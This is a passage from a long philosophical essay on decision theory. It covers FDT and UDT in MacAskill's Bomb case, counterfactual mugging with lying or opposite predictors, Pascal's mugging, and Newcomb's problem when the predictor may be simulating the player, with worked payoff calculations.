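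Abram Demski explains the standard behind this defence in a reply below MacAskill's essay. He holds that a decision problem should come with a well-specified way of putting agents into it, which he calls the construction, and that we should judge agents by how they fare across everything the construction could produce. MacAskill's story starts with the bomb already in view, but the stated error rate implies that other outcomes were possible, and Demski counts them too. On this standard, an agent who takes Left dies once in 10²⁴ cases, while one who takes Right pays $100 almost every time. Left is the better policy unless she values her life at more than $10²⁶.

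Both sides assume that the Predictor forecast how she would respond to a visible bomb. Another commenter on the essay notices that the story doesn't settle this. The simulated agent may have seen an empty Left box, and if so, she would simply have taken it. A real agent who sees a bomb then knows that the Predictor has made its one mistake. Her response to a bomb played no part in the forecast, so even a follower of UDT pays the $100. To get the startling advice, the Predictor must have asked what she would do on seeing the bomb. (If it found out by showing a bomb to a simulated copy of her, she might wonder whether she is the copy.)

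### A predictor who might be guessing

No agent could have learned from a track record that the Predictor errs only once in a trillion trillion forecasts. The following illustration therefore replaces MacAskill's stipulated error rate with a prior that an agent might actually hold. She thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that the Predictor tosses a coin to decide whether to plant the bomb, and that otherwise it is as reliable as MacAskill stipulates.

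If she is disposed to take Left, she will now find a bomb there with a probability of

½ × 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻²⁴,

or almost exactly one in two million. If she values her life at V, this policy costs her V/2,000,000 on average, while the policy of taking Right when she sees a bomb costs her almost exactly $100. Taking Left is therefore the better policy only if V is below about $200 million. The limit changes in proportion as she becomes more or less suspicious:

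| Chance that the Predictor tosses a coin | Value of life above which paying $100 is the better policy |
|---|---|
| 0 | $100 trillion trillion |
| 1 in a billion | $200 billion |
| 1 in a million | $200 million |
| 1 in 50,000 | $10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $200,000 |

US government departments value a life at somewhat over $10 million when they weigh small risks. An agent who used a figure of $10 million would still do better with the policy of taking Left if there were a one-in-a-million chance that a coin toss decided whether Left held a bomb, since the risk would cost her $5 on average. If that chance were above one in 50,000, she would do better to pay the $100. It is hard to see how anyone could confidently rule out a chance that high. The coin stands for anything that might put a bomb in the box regardless of her disposition, including a practical joker, a faulty simulation or a false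 story about how the Predictor works.

FDT's advice to take the bomb therefore depends on MacAskill's prior, which gives such possibilities almost no probability. With a prior that most people would find reasonable, a follower of FDT pays the $100. In the transparent Newcomb problem, the same doubts hardly matter. She gives up only $1,000 for a good chance of a million, so she can leave the $1,000 even if she thinks the Predictor is probably guessing.

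This recalculation doesn't fully answer MacAskill's objection. According to FDT, someone who values her life at $10 million and puts the chance that the Predictor tossed a coin at one in a million should still take Left. If she is disposed to do so, a coin toss would put a bomb there half the time, while a skilled Predictor would put one there only once in 10²⁴ forecasts. Once she sees the bomb, the odds that the Predictor tossed a coin are therefore about 500,000 trillion to one. She would burn to death for the sake of a policy while almost certain that nobody had predicted her choice.

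An agent with the same prior who is disposed to take Right learns almost nothing from seeing the bomb. A skilled Predictor would certainly have left her one, so the chance of a coin toss falls only from one in a million to one in two million.

### Beliefs from before or after?

A follower of FDT could try to account for this by updating her beliefs about the Predictor while still treating the bomb's presence as dependent on her decision. This compromise gives her unstable advice. Suppose that she values her life at $10 million and expects to take Right. Seeing the bomb then leaves her confident that the Predictor is skilled, so she calculates that a procedure that outputs "Left" would almost certainly have kept the bomb away, and she switches to Left. But if she takes Left, the bomb is overwhelming evidence of a coin toss, so she switches back. She has to either stick with her earlier beliefs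 or update completely. If she updates completely, she will pay the $100 for the same reason as a causal decision theorist.

Under Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of FDT, she sticks with her earlier beliefs. MacAskill thinks this can't be right in general. Suppose he used to expect to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but has now tasted both and prefers hummus. By his prior, avocado is the better choice, yet he should obviously order hummus. Demski replies that the prior is for judging policies, and that the best policy by MacAskill's prior is to order whichever sandwich he turns out to prefer.

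Demski's answer generalises. From the prior, the value of a policy is

Σ P(o | policy) × (value, given o, of the act that the policy assigns to o),

where the sum runs over everything the agent might observe. If the probability of each observation is the same under every policy, she can maximise each term separately, and that is the same as updating on what she sees and then choosing the best act. Tasting a sandwich is like this, and so is reading a Predictor's record with other people, at least if it doesn't depend on how she herself would choose. She can update on such evidence and lose nothing. A full box or a visible bomb is different because the probability that she will see it depends on how she would respond to it.

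So the prior that matters for FDT can include everything she has learned that doesn't depend on her own policy, not just the beliefs she was born with. Suppose she finds a coin next to the bomb, with a signed confession that the Predictor tossed it. If only a guessing Predictor would leave these behind, she can adopt the policy of paying $100 whenever she finds them. A skilled Predictor would still foresee that she takes Left when there is no confession, and would leave Left empty. She can therefore save her life without losing any of the benefits of taking Left in those cases. She can't do this if the bomb is her only evidence of a coin toss, because a skilled Predictor would respond to a policy of paying whenever she sees a bomb by planting one.

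MacAskill doubts that an agent has reason to care how she would have done in possible worlds she now knows are not her own. He would assess dispositions and acts separately, each by its expected effects, so someone might be right to have become a person who takes Left but wrong to take it. MacIntosh's objection to Gauthier leads to a similar split. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a causal decision theorist who could change how she decides would stop using CDT for future problems of this kind, and they don't want to call a theory rational if it recommends its own replacement. Some causal decision theorists accept that CDT has this consequence.

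Even a causal decision theorist would gladly have committed to a choice before any Predictor examined her, but the agent in Bomb, as described, never had that chance. She faces two boxes, the Predictor is long dead, and the story doesn't explain how she got there. Demski's standard requires an explanation, and anyone who gives one must decide how often bombs appear for reasons unrelated to her.

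## What if the predictor might be lying or reward the opposite choice?

The agent in Bomb can see the bomb, but in counterfactual mugging she has only the word of the Predictor (the mugger) about the coin and the reward. It tells her that the coin fell tails, and that on heads she would have received $10,000 for being willing to pay $100 now. Followers of CDT and EDT refuse to pay whether or not this is true. But a follower of UDT has to consider how likely the Predictor is to be honest, and whether some other being might reward her for refusing.

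### A mugger who never pays

Suppose, as an illustration, that some muggers are liars. A liar always asks for $100 and never pays anybody. Let h be the prior probability that the mugger is honest and predicts perfectly. An honest mugger is worth $4,950 on average to an agent who pays when asked, and a liar costs her $100. Judged from the prior, paying is the better policy when

h × $4,950 > (1 − h) × $100,

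so h must exceed 100/5,050, or about 0.02. She can afford to meet 49 liars for every honest mugger.

The request for money is evidence that the mugger is lying, because a liar always asks and an honest mugger asks only if the coin lands tails. An agent at this threshold starts with a probability of about 2% that the mugger is honest, and hearing the request lowers it to 1%. That 1% is the ratio of the price to the prize, which plays the same role here as K/M does in Newcomb's problem.

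An honest mugger may also misjudge people. Suppose it forecasts her answer correctly with probability R, whether she would pay or refuse. Paying then raises her chance of the prize on heads from 1 − R to R. If the mugger is certain to be honest, paying is better when R exceeds 0.505. Accuracy matters more if the mugger might be lying. For paying to be better, the probability h that it is honest must exceed about 0.025 at R = 0.9 and about 0.095 at R = 0.6.

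If she became known for paying, more liars would approach her, since anyone can tell the story. She could respond by paying only muggers who can point to past winners, but a liar can invent winners as easily as a track record.

A comment on *Counterfactual Mugging* describes a case in which most of the story can be checked. A company sells $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize. While a woman is out, her neighbour Bob buys a ticket for her in front of other neighbours, and it loses. He now wants her to repay the $100. She knows that the draw took place and what the odds were, so she only has to trust Bob about what he would have done with the winnings. Some readers would pay him. One reader points out that the two outcomes may not be linked, because Bob might have given her the prize without considering whether she would have repaid him for a losing ticket. Another says that the $100 is an investment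 in a friendship, which would give even a causal decision theorist a reason to pay.

### The opposite predictor

An agent who would pay the mugger loses $100 if the predictor is lying, but she can miss out on $10,000 if it rewards refusal. *The counterfactual anti-mugging*, a 2009 forum comment that a later reader credits to a user called Caspian, introduces a being named No-mega, which is as trustworthy as the mugger. No-mega asks the agent no questions and offers her no choices. It works out what she would have done if the mugger had asked her for $100, then gives her $10,000 if she would have refused and nothing if she would have paid.

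Caspian then imagines a box that contains No-mega with probability p and the mugger otherwise, and asks what the agent should commit herself to before she opens it. If she would pay the mugger, she expects (1 − p) × $4,950. If she would refuse, she expects p × $10,000. Paying is the better policy when

(1 − p) × $4,950 > p × $10,000,

which means that p must be below 4,950/14,950, or about 0.33. (A later reply to Caspian arrives at 9/29, or 0.31, because it counts the $100 as a tenth of the prize instead of a hundredth.) No-mega can therefore reverse UDT's advice even if it is only half as likely as the mugger. It rewards a refuser every time, whereas the mugger rewards a payer only on heads.

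In 2010, another forum user concluded that any intention to pay or refuse is a guess, because nobody knows whether muggers outnumber their opposites. The same user reported that Nesov, who devised the problem, had admitted to not knowing what to do if it happened in real life.

winwonce, a LessWrong user, turned the idea into an argument in a forum post of November 2020. The post gives the opposite predictor a prior probability of ½ and each result of the mugger's coin ¼. Paying is then worth $2,475 and refusing $5,000, so a follower of UDT should refuse. By the time the mugger appears, she knows that she lives in the mugger's world, and she may feel tempted to pay. But by then she also knows that the coin fell tails. If she is going to use what she has learned, she should refuse for that reason.

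The arithmetic is right, so the dispute is about the ½.

### Can she leave it out?

One commenter objected that winwonce's move would leave UDT without a settled verdict on any thought experiment. If anyone may add a being that rewards refusers, someone else may add one that gives $50,000 to payers, or one that rewards people for cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma, or for defecting. A reply in *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?* similarly argues that thought experiments exist to test particular features of a theory, so if anti-muggers interfere with one, we should change the experiment until they don't.

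This is a good rule for reading thought experiments. Nesov's puzzle is about whether a benefit on heads can justify a cost on tails, and opposite predictors are a distraction from that. But an agent who really meets a mugger can't assume they don't exist, and the objection suggests that she has the same trouble with other problems. Suppose that Newcomb's Predictor is perfect, and that an opposite predictor gives $1,000,000 to anyone who would take both boxes from the Predictor. Under UDT, one-boxing is the better policy only if the opposite predictor has less than 49.97% of their combined prior probability. One-boxing is safer than paying the mugger, because the Predictor always rewards one-boxers, but an equally likely opposite predictor would still make two-boxing the better policy.

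winwonce answered that in most problems a stray god is an arbitrary wager, which one should ignore, but that here the commitment to pay is itself a wager on a particular god, so one should ignore that too. The commenter replied that UDT has no default option. That reply is correct. An agent who refuses is betting on the opposite predictor just as much as an agent who pays is betting on the mugger.

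Perhaps the opposites cancel out. For every unspecified being that rewards refusers there could be another, sometimes called Yes-mega, that rewards payers. If the mugger has prior probability m, and beings that give $10,000 to refusers and to payers have probabilities n and y, paying is better when

m × $4,950 > (n − y) × $10,000.

If n and y are equal, they cancel out however large they are, but they have to be very nearly equal. If each kind is a thousand times as likely as the mugger, and those that reward refusers are 0.05% more common than those that reward payers, she should refuse. A participant in the 2010 discussion who argued for cancellation admitted being uneasy about this, especially when the stakes are high.

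Description length gives a more specific reason to favour the mugger. A commenter in *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?*, whom another participant calls Paul, says that a real agent would pay because muggers are more likely than anti-muggers under a broad prior such as the universal prior. This prior, also known as Solomonoff's, roughly halves the weight of a hypothesis for every extra bit needed to describe it. One of winwonce's critics argues that the opposite predictor should need more bits because it rewards people according to how they would play the mugger's game. Its description must therefore include that game as well as the being itself. The critic first supposes that this takes 2,000 bits instead of 1,000, and later settles for a difference of 100.

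Far fewer extra bits would be enough. The opposite predictor stops affecting her decision once it is less than 0.495 times as likely as the mugger, and two extra bits would make it a quarter as likely. But an opposite predictor can be described without referring to the mugger. Demski (2024), in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, imagines an agent who starts out with a 50% probability of ending up in Lizard World, where the inhabitants value acting on updated beliefs for its own sake and richly reward anyone whose policy is to do so. That rule penalises paying the mugger, and it may well be shorter than a description of the mugger's coin, price and prize. If the lizards offered a larger reward, such as $10 million, they would have to be about 2,000 times less likely than the mugger before she could ignore them, which would take 11 extra bits. Weighting by description length therefore works well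 against beings that copy the mugger's game, but not against simpler ones.

### Why being asked doesn't settle it

The most natural reply is that only the mugger has appeared, not its opposite. One commenter recommends a broad policy of cooperating with beings we have good reason to think exist, which would include the mugger once it has appeared.

Under UDT, she cannot use the encounter in this way. Judged from the prior, a policy of paying is worth P(mugger) × $4,950 and one of refusing is worth P(opposite) × $10,000. When the mugger asks for $100, she learns which part of her policy to carry out, but neither probability changes.

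Usually this makes no practical difference, as a critic of winwonce shows with an example involving two buttons. A sign has a 75% chance of offering $5 for pressing the red button and a 25% chance of offering $5 for pressing the green one. A follower of UDT who sees the green offer presses green, even though her prior still favours red, because her policy can contain a separate instruction for each sign. It can't contain separate instructions for the mugger and its opposite, because the opposite predictor never asks her for anything and looks only at what she would do if the mugger asked.

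She can still learn about a being that is in front of her. Suppose she is playing Newcomb's game and starts with even odds on whether she faces the usual Predictor or one that fills the box for two-boxers, each 99% accurate. Each earlier one-boxer she sees collect the million multiplies the odds in favor of the usual Predictor by 99, so three of them bring the odds to nearly a million to one. A follower of EDT will then take one box. A follower of UDT can do the same, because her policy can prescribe one box after this record and both boxes after the opposite record. But she can't use observation to dismiss an absent being that rewards her for what she would do here.

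Even a proof that no opposite predictor exists would not help the agent decide. The participants in the 2010 discussion considered a mugger that gives such a proof before asking for the money. In another possible world, the opposite predictor appears and proves that there is no mugger. Each proof is correct in its own world, but the agent's answer to the mugger determines what she receives in both. One participant concluded that the mugger would have to prove the stronger claim that the opposite predictor had deserved a negligible prior all along.

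A commenter who essentially agreed with winwonce conceded that the prior matters much more for UDT than for CDT or EDT, and that UDT might do almost anything in a given situation, depending on its prior. The same commenter still thinks it most useful to analyse one problem at a time and leave such influences out. Another replied that CDT and EDT depend on their priors too, since a refrigerator might fall out of the sky onto the boxes. That is true, but a causal decision theorist who looks up and sees no refrigerator can stop considering it, while a follower of UDT has to keep considering an opposite predictor even after failing to meet one.

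A comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* gives a better parallel. Someone might be convinced from the start that a god who never otherwise intervenes will reward her after death for not eating apples. She could then avoid apples all her life, whichever theory she followed. The commenter asks why reasonable priors would not solve both problems, and they would if she had them. But under EDT, she would change her mind if she found good evidence against that god. Under UDT, she could find conclusive evidence that the god does not exist in her world and still avoid apples, for the sake of other worlds where the god does exist and judges her by what she does in this one.

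### Pascal's mugging

winwonce compares a commitment to pay with Pascal's wager. A closer relative is Pascal's mugging, which Yudkowsky named in 2007 and Bostrom retold as a dialogue in 2009. In Bostrom's version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return twice its value the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him. The mugger keeps raising the offer until even a minute chance that he is honest makes it worth accepting, and finally gets the wallet in exchange for a promise of 1,000 quadrillion happy days.

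The counterfactual mugger could use the same method. To justify paying after she has heard the request, the agent needs a probability that the mugger is honest above the ratio of price to prize. That threshold is 1% for a prize of $10,000, but one in 100 million for a prize of $10 billion. Commenters on *Counterfactual Mugging* also made the demand more extreme. One imagined a mugger that might have revealed the secrets of safe artificial intelligence if the coin had landed heads, but asks the agent to murder 15 people when it lands tails. Another replied that someone who seems to be facing this choice is more likely to have gone insane. Insanity affects the calculation in the same way as a lying mugger, since the agent would commit the murders when there had never been a prize.

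Pascal could defend himself by holding that the probability of honesty falls at least as fast as the promised reward grows, or that there is a limit to how good any outcome can be. Either defence would also protect a follower of UDT from extravagant liars, but not from the opposite predictor, which offers no more than the mugger does. If both prizes grow together, the $100 becomes negligible and the break-even point rises only from 0.331 to one third. Only the ratio of the two beings' probabilities matters, so it makes no difference how improbable they both are. The opposite predictor causes trouble even at ordinary stakes, whereas Pascal's difficulty comes from multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous rewards.

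CDT and EDT are also vulnerable to Pascal's mugging, since handing over the wallet would bring about the reward if the mugger were honest. But Pascal will know by the next day whether the mugger kept his word, and can treat the next one accordingly. A UDT agent that pays after tails doesn't find out whether the predictor would have rewarded it after heads.

### What may an updateless agent learn?

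The author of *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?* presents UDT's defenders with a dilemma. If the agent updates on meeting the mugger, why doesn't she also update on the coin? If she updates on neither, only her original prior matters, and it may contain anything. Most people who say that UDT pays are in effect choosing a third course, in which she updates on the mugger's existence but not on the coin:

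| What the agent updates on | If the opposite's prior is 0.5 | If the opposite's prior is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the mugger nor the coin | Refuse | Pay |
| The mugger, but not the coin | Pay | Pay |
| Both | Refuse | Refuse |

This gives the familiar verdict whatever the prior, but treating the two facts differently needs a justification. In the 2020 discussion, a defender of UDT admitted that the only reason to set aside the coin and not the mugger is that doing so produces a problem one can solve. The agent can also lose money by her own prior. If it gives the opposite predictor a probability of 0.5, she gives up $2,525 on average by paying.

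*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024) treats this as an instance of a general trade-off. An agent who acts on a fact can respond to the world as it is, but can no longer coordinate with versions of herself for whom the fact is different. A range of theories falls between updating on everything and updating on nothing, each updating on some kinds of information but not others. Soto doubts that a simple rule can choose among them, because whether a fact is safe to learn depends on who else might be predicting the agent, and the agent may have to learn more to find that out.

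Demski proposes that an agent update on everything, but late. In the motivating example, a mugger returns every week to ask for another $100 because of the same coin toss. Had the coin landed heads, the mugger would have brought $10,000 every week. A follower of UDT pays forever, since the calculation never changes. Many people would feel foolish by the hundredth week, and Demski suspects they would feel worse if the mugger had used a digit of π instead of a coin. Under a condition called Eventual Learning, the agent follows UDT with a prior that includes everything she learned up to some earlier date, and this date moves forward without limit. She therefore eventually stops paying for any particular coin toss. Demski hopes she could still learn to pay a mugger who tosses a new coin each time.

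Suppose her prior lags one year behind. The mugger with the single coin then collects $5,200 before she stops paying. If she has known for more than a year that she lives on Earth, she can ignore Lizard World. But the lag doesn't help when she first meets a mugger, because she learns in the same moment that the mugger exists and that the coin fell tails. Her prior will leave out both facts for a year and then include both. She can separate them only if she already knew about muggers, for instance because she had long known of people who collected the $10,000. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* imagined such a world, in which the mugger is a known feature of life and has always kept its promises. Demski therefore thinks these backstories matter more to a decision problem than people usually assume.

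Defenders of UDT can object that an agent who updates at all will sometimes regret it, judged by her earlier prior, and so has a reason to make herself fully updateless. Demski answers that this reason is only as good as the prior. An agent who starts with a broad prior has given weight to a lot of nonsense, and she can know this. Someone building an artificial agent, and unsure which of two priors matches human beliefs, would want the agent to learn which one does and use it, instead of giving each half the weight forever.

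Demski also considers letting the possible worlds bargain over a policy, so that a world that demands too much, as Lizard World does, gets little influence. The proposal is still a sketch, and it has trouble with the original mugging. There, the tails branch gives up $100 and gets nothing in return, so that branch would agree only as part of some larger bargain.

Everyone so far assumes the opposite predictor was in the prior from the start, but most people don't think of one until somebody mentions it. Yudkowsky raised this in reply to Caspian, saying that he would get No-mega's money only if No-mega asked what he would do if he knew about No-mega. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, propose a rule for such discoveries. When an agent becomes aware of a new possibility, she should work out what prior she ought to have given it originally. Then, among the policies that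 fit what she has already done, she should follow the one that looks best from this revised prior. This isn't Bayesian updating, because the old prior gave the new possibility no probability to update.

Their example is a game of Chicken, in which Alice and another driver can each swerve or dare. The other driver predicts Alice's policy and moves first. A normal driver swerves if Alice would dare no matter what, so daring looks like her best policy. Then the other driver dares, and it occurs to her that some drivers might be crazy and dare whatever she does. She loses 10 in a crash and 1 by swerving, so she swerves if she thinks she should have given crazy drivers a prior above 1/10. A normal driver who foresees this can dare in order to make her think of crazy drivers. Macé and colleagues accept that she can be exploited this way, because otherwise she would have to ignore crazy drivers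 even after thinking of them.

The rule allows an agent to stop paying muggers once she learns about opposite predictors, but it doesn't tell her what prior probability she should have given them. A comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* adds that she may also revise her prior by reflecting on the principles for setting priors. Her choice of principle can determine whether she pays. If she divides her probability equally among the beings she has thought of, the opposite predictor, No-mega, gets ½ and she refuses. If she then thinks of Yes-mega, each of the three gets a third, No-mega and Yes-mega cancel out, and she pays. A fourth being that gives $10,000 to refusers would make her refuse again. A mugger who knew she reasoned this way could get her to pay by mentioning Yes-mega before asking for the $100.

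## What if the predictor works by simulating you?

If the Predictor made its forecast by running a detailed simulation of the agent, she can no longer take for granted that she is the person whose money is at stake. She could still assume this if she doubted only the Predictor's skill, its honesty or what it rewards. Uncertainty about whether she is that person may give even a causal decision theorist a reason to leave the $1,000.

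### The copy inside the Predictor

In the November 2005 blog post *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, Aaronson notes that a player can base her choice on anything about herself. He imagines one whose mind wanders from the Predictor to a patronising counsellor at summer camp. She counts the letters in "Camp Kirkville", "Andrew" and "candy bar", gets 27, and takes one box because 27 is odd. A Predictor that reliably foresees such choices must also foresee the memory and the counting. Aaronson calls this task "you-complete", meaning that anyone who can do it can predict everything else about her. Such a Predictor must be running a simulation detailed enough to be a second copy of her. The copy thinks exactly what she thinks, so she can't tell which one she is. If she is the copy, her choice decides whether the Predictor fills the real box, without any influence running backwards in time.

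Neal made much the same argument in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006). Aaronson returned to it in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), calling it the only justification for one-boxing that made sense to him. David Lewis, a two-boxer, had come close in 1979, when he wrote that "the potentially predictive process par excellence is simulation" and imagined a replica of himself facing a replica of his predicament. Neal finds it strange that Lewis didn't ask how he would know he was not the replica.

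Neal (2026) works out the payoffs. All the amounts below go to the real player, and Neal assumes that the copy wants her to have them.

| | She is real, and the copy takes one box | She is real, and the copy takes both | She is the copy, and the real player takes one box | She is the copy, and the real player takes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
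| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Gain from taking one | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Two-boxing no longer dominates. If she is equally likely to be the player or the copy, a causal decision theorist values one-boxing more highly by

½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500.

What the other one does makes no difference to this figure, so it is the same at any accuracy.

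An evidential decision theorist also treats her choice as evidence about the other one's. If the two choose alike with probability R, her expected values are

EU(one box) = R × M + (1 − R) × (M + K)/2

EU(both boxes) = R × K + (1 − R) × (M + K)/2,

and one-boxing is better by R × (M − K), or $999,000 × R. This is positive for any R above zero, so the evidential threshold of 0.5005 disappears. With a nearly perfect simulation, the evidential figure is about twice the causal one because it includes the gain from the other one's matching choice. At R = 0.5, her choice tells her nothing about the other one's, and both theories give $499,500.

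These results assume that any mistakes come from the simulation. Neal also mentions the possibility that the simulation is accurate but a careless assistant sometimes fills the boxes wrongly. To illustrate, a copy that takes one box in that case raises the chance of a full box by only 2R − 1. With even odds of being the copy, a causal decision theorist then takes one box only if (2R − 1) × M is more than K, so the threshold is again 0.5005.

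### How likely must a simulation be?

She doesn't need even odds. If c is her probability of being the copy, one-boxing gains cM and costs (1 − c)K, so a causal decision theorist takes one box when

c > K/(M + K).

At the usual stakes, this is 1/1,001, or just under 0.001. If M is only ten times K, it is 1/11.

Most players would not know whether the Predictor simulates people at all. To get from the probability s that it does to the probability c that she is the copy, she has to decide how to count observers. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, show the difficulty with a Predictor that simulates the player half the time and otherwise tosses a coin to decide whether to fill the box. On one view, known as halfing, she would have found herself facing the boxes either way, so facing them is no evidence of a simulation.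 She keeps s at ½ and splits it between the player and the copy, so her chance of being the copy is ¼. On the rival view, thirding, a world with two observers in her position counts twice as much as a world with one, and her chance of being the copy is ⅓. (The names come from the Sleeping Beauty problem, a puzzle about a woman who wakes once or twice, depending on a coin toss, and can't remember any earlier waking.)

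The following table, an own illustration, extends the two views to any s:

| | Chance of being the copy | Smallest s that favours one box | If M is ten times K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfing | s/2 | 2K/(M + K), about 0.002 | 0.18 |
| Thirding | s/(1 + s) | K/M, or 0.001 | 0.1 |

The thirder's threshold is also the one she would have chosen in advance. Before any simulation, a one-boxing policy gains M with probability s and costs K for certain, so it pays on average when s exceeds K/M. If s is 0.0015, the policy is worth $500 on average, but a causal decision theorist who follows halfing takes both boxes. Cooper and colleagues cite a general result by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein that, where predictions rely on exact copies, CDT with thirding always allows the policy that looks best in advance.

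A track record can take her past either threshold, as it did when she suspected an accomplice. If we replace the accomplice in that example with perfect simulation and keep the same priors, a thirder again takes one box after 66 correct forecasts in a row, and a halfer after 73. A commenter on Aaronson's post thought trickery with the boxes was a simpler explanation of a perfect record. A causal decision theorist doesn't need to choose between simulation and trickery, since either is a reason to take one box.

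Another commenter, Wolfgang, argued that the Predictor doesn't have to simulate a whole person, because her choice of boxes may depend on a small part of her brain. He added that if Aaronson's argument became famous, the Predictor would only have to check whether a player knew and accepted it. A player convinced by the argument would then be easy to predict without a simulation, and so would lose her reason for taking one box. But at Newcomb's stakes, she would need to be at least 99.8% sure that the Predictor had used such a shortcut before taking both boxes. She could be that sure about Neal's 70% accurate Predictor if she knew that it used only statistics about groups.

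It may also be impossible to simulate anyone well enough. Quantum mechanics rules out copying an unknown physical state exactly without disturbing it. Neal guesses that measurements of the brain's coarser features could still produce a conscious being much like the player, but that with some players, that being would often choose differently from them. If so, this method could not predict those players' choices almost perfectly, and Neal doubts that any other method could.

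### Would the copy have experiences, and would it care?

Neal assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works, not on what it is made of. Someone who rejects it might say the simulation is a "zombie" that behaves like her but experiences nothing. Since she is conscious, she would know she was not the simulation. Neal would then treat the forecast like one based on group statistics and take both boxes.

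Someone who is unsure about functionalism can multiply its probability by s. If she is certain that the Predictor simulates her, she should take one box unless she is at least 99.8% sure that simulations have no experiences. Few people who have followed the debate about consciousness could be that sure. The decision might be close if she gives simulation only a 1% chance, because she should then take one box only if she gives functionalism a probability of at least about 10% if she is a thirder, or 20% if she is a halfer.

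Cooper and colleagues suggest that she might be able to identify with the Predictor's forecast even if nobody has run a simulation. This assumes that something is a copy of her if it acts as she does. But a forecast that experiences nothing can't wonder which box to take, as she is doing, so it is hard to see how she could be uncertain whether she is one.

For CDT to recommend taking one box, the copy must also care about the real player's money. The copy will presumably stop existing soon after it chooses, so if it cares only about itself, neither choice benefits it. A player who cares only about herself should therefore decide as if she were real, and CDT again tells her to take both boxes. Neal finds this indifference bizarre in someone whose thoughts are almost identical to the real player's and who is never sure that she isn't the real player. Neal adds that "I" changes from minute to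 minute, so a person who cares nothing for others very like her would have trouble explaining why she cares about her own future. The 2006 paper also offers a simpler solution, which is that the player may have planned to give the money to charity, in which case she and the copy would want to benefit the same charity.

One-boxing can still be better if the copy cares less about the real player's money than the player does. If you are equally likely to be the copy or the player, and the copy values the player's dollars at a fraction w of their value to the player, one-boxing is better when wM exceeds K. At the usual stakes of M = $1,000,000 and K = $1,000, w only has to exceed 0.001.

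A reader of Aaronson's *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18* asked what the simulated player would find when it opened the box. Aaronson answered that it doesn't matter, because knowing you might be the copy should change your behaviour but not your goals, which remain focused on the real you. The copy might find money or nothing, or might vanish as soon as it had chosen. But if it expected to keep living in the simulation and spend the money there, it could have goals of its own, and might do better by them if it took both boxes.

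### Dr. Evil

The remaining premise is that she is as likely to be the copy as the player. Elga (2004), in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, defends this premise with a story. Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from his moon base when he gets a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies. Its members have made a duplicate of him in a replica of his base, and the duplicate is having exactly the same experiences, including reading the message. They will torture the duplicate unless he surrenders within ten minutes. Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should be as confident that he is the duplicate as that he is Dr. Evil, and should surrender.

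More generally, Elga holds that two predicaments deserve equal credence if they belong to the same possible world and feel exactly alike from the inside. Without the same-world condition, everyone would have to give even odds to being a deluded brain in a vat, which Elga calls absurd. The condition also prevents the principle from settling the dispute between halfers and thirders. If the Predictor has simulated the player, she should give equal credence to being the original and being the copy, since both are in the same world. But the principle doesn't determine how confident she should be that the Predictor simulates anyone, because that possibility and its alternative belong to different worlds.

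Elga's argument concerns a sleeper called Al. During the night, researchers toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads, and they duplicate him however it lands. When he wakes, he might be Al or the duplicate, and the coin might have landed either way. Elga makes three claims about how confident he should be in heads:

- It should be 10%.
- It should still be 10% on the assumption that he is Al.
- It should also be 10% on the assumption that he is either Al after heads or the duplicate after tails.

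The second claim implies that "Al after tails" is nine times as likely as "Al after heads". The third implies that "the duplicate after tails" is also nine times as likely as "Al after heads". So if the coin landed tails, he is equally likely to be Al or the duplicate, and the first claim then implies the same for heads.

The third claim is the controversial one. Elga supports it with a variant in which the researchers let Al wake after heads and the duplicate wake after tails, and put the other into a coma. Someone would wake up feeling the same way in either case, so whoever wakes learns nothing about the coin. He should keep his confidence in heads at 10%, which makes him 90% sure that he is the duplicate.

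Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, replies that this confuses risk with uncertainty. A gambler at a fair roulette wheel faces risk, because she has good reason to assign each number a particular probability. Someone wondering about the price of copper in twenty years faces uncertainty, because she has no such reason. In the coma case, the waking man knows that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al. Elga uses the known odds of the coin to fix the odds of being Al. Weatherson thinks the man's uncertainty about who he is may instead make him uncertain about the coin. In a parallel case, Mack rolls a die to decide which of six horses to back. Jane, who knows nothing about horses, gives each number on the die a probability of one in six. When she hears that Mack has won, she learns that the die landed on two if and only if horse two won, and she no longer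 has good reason to assign those probabilities.

Weatherson holds that a person may represent such uncertainty by a range of probabilities. To treat the two predicaments alike, the person need only give them the same range, such as 0.4 to 0.6, 0.2 to 0.8, or even 0 to 1.

This makes less difference to Newcomb's problem than it seems. If a causal decision theorist's probability of being the copy ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, she values one-boxing at between $199,200 and $799,800 more than two-boxing, so one-boxing is better at every probability in the range. Only a range that extends below 0.001 can leave the choice unsettled. If it runs from 0 to 1, one-boxing might cost her $1,000 or gain her $1 million, and she needs some further rule for choosing under uncertainty.

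Weatherson also points out that Elga has to reject certain theories of evidence. Some philosophers hold that if a person knows she has hands, that fact is part of her evidence, even though a handless duplicate would feel just as sure. On such a theory, the real player might have evidence that the copy lacks, and she could take both boxes if this evidence made her more than 99.9% confident that she is real. However, she could not tell by introspection that she had this evidence, and Weatherson grants that Elga would reject the theory anyway.

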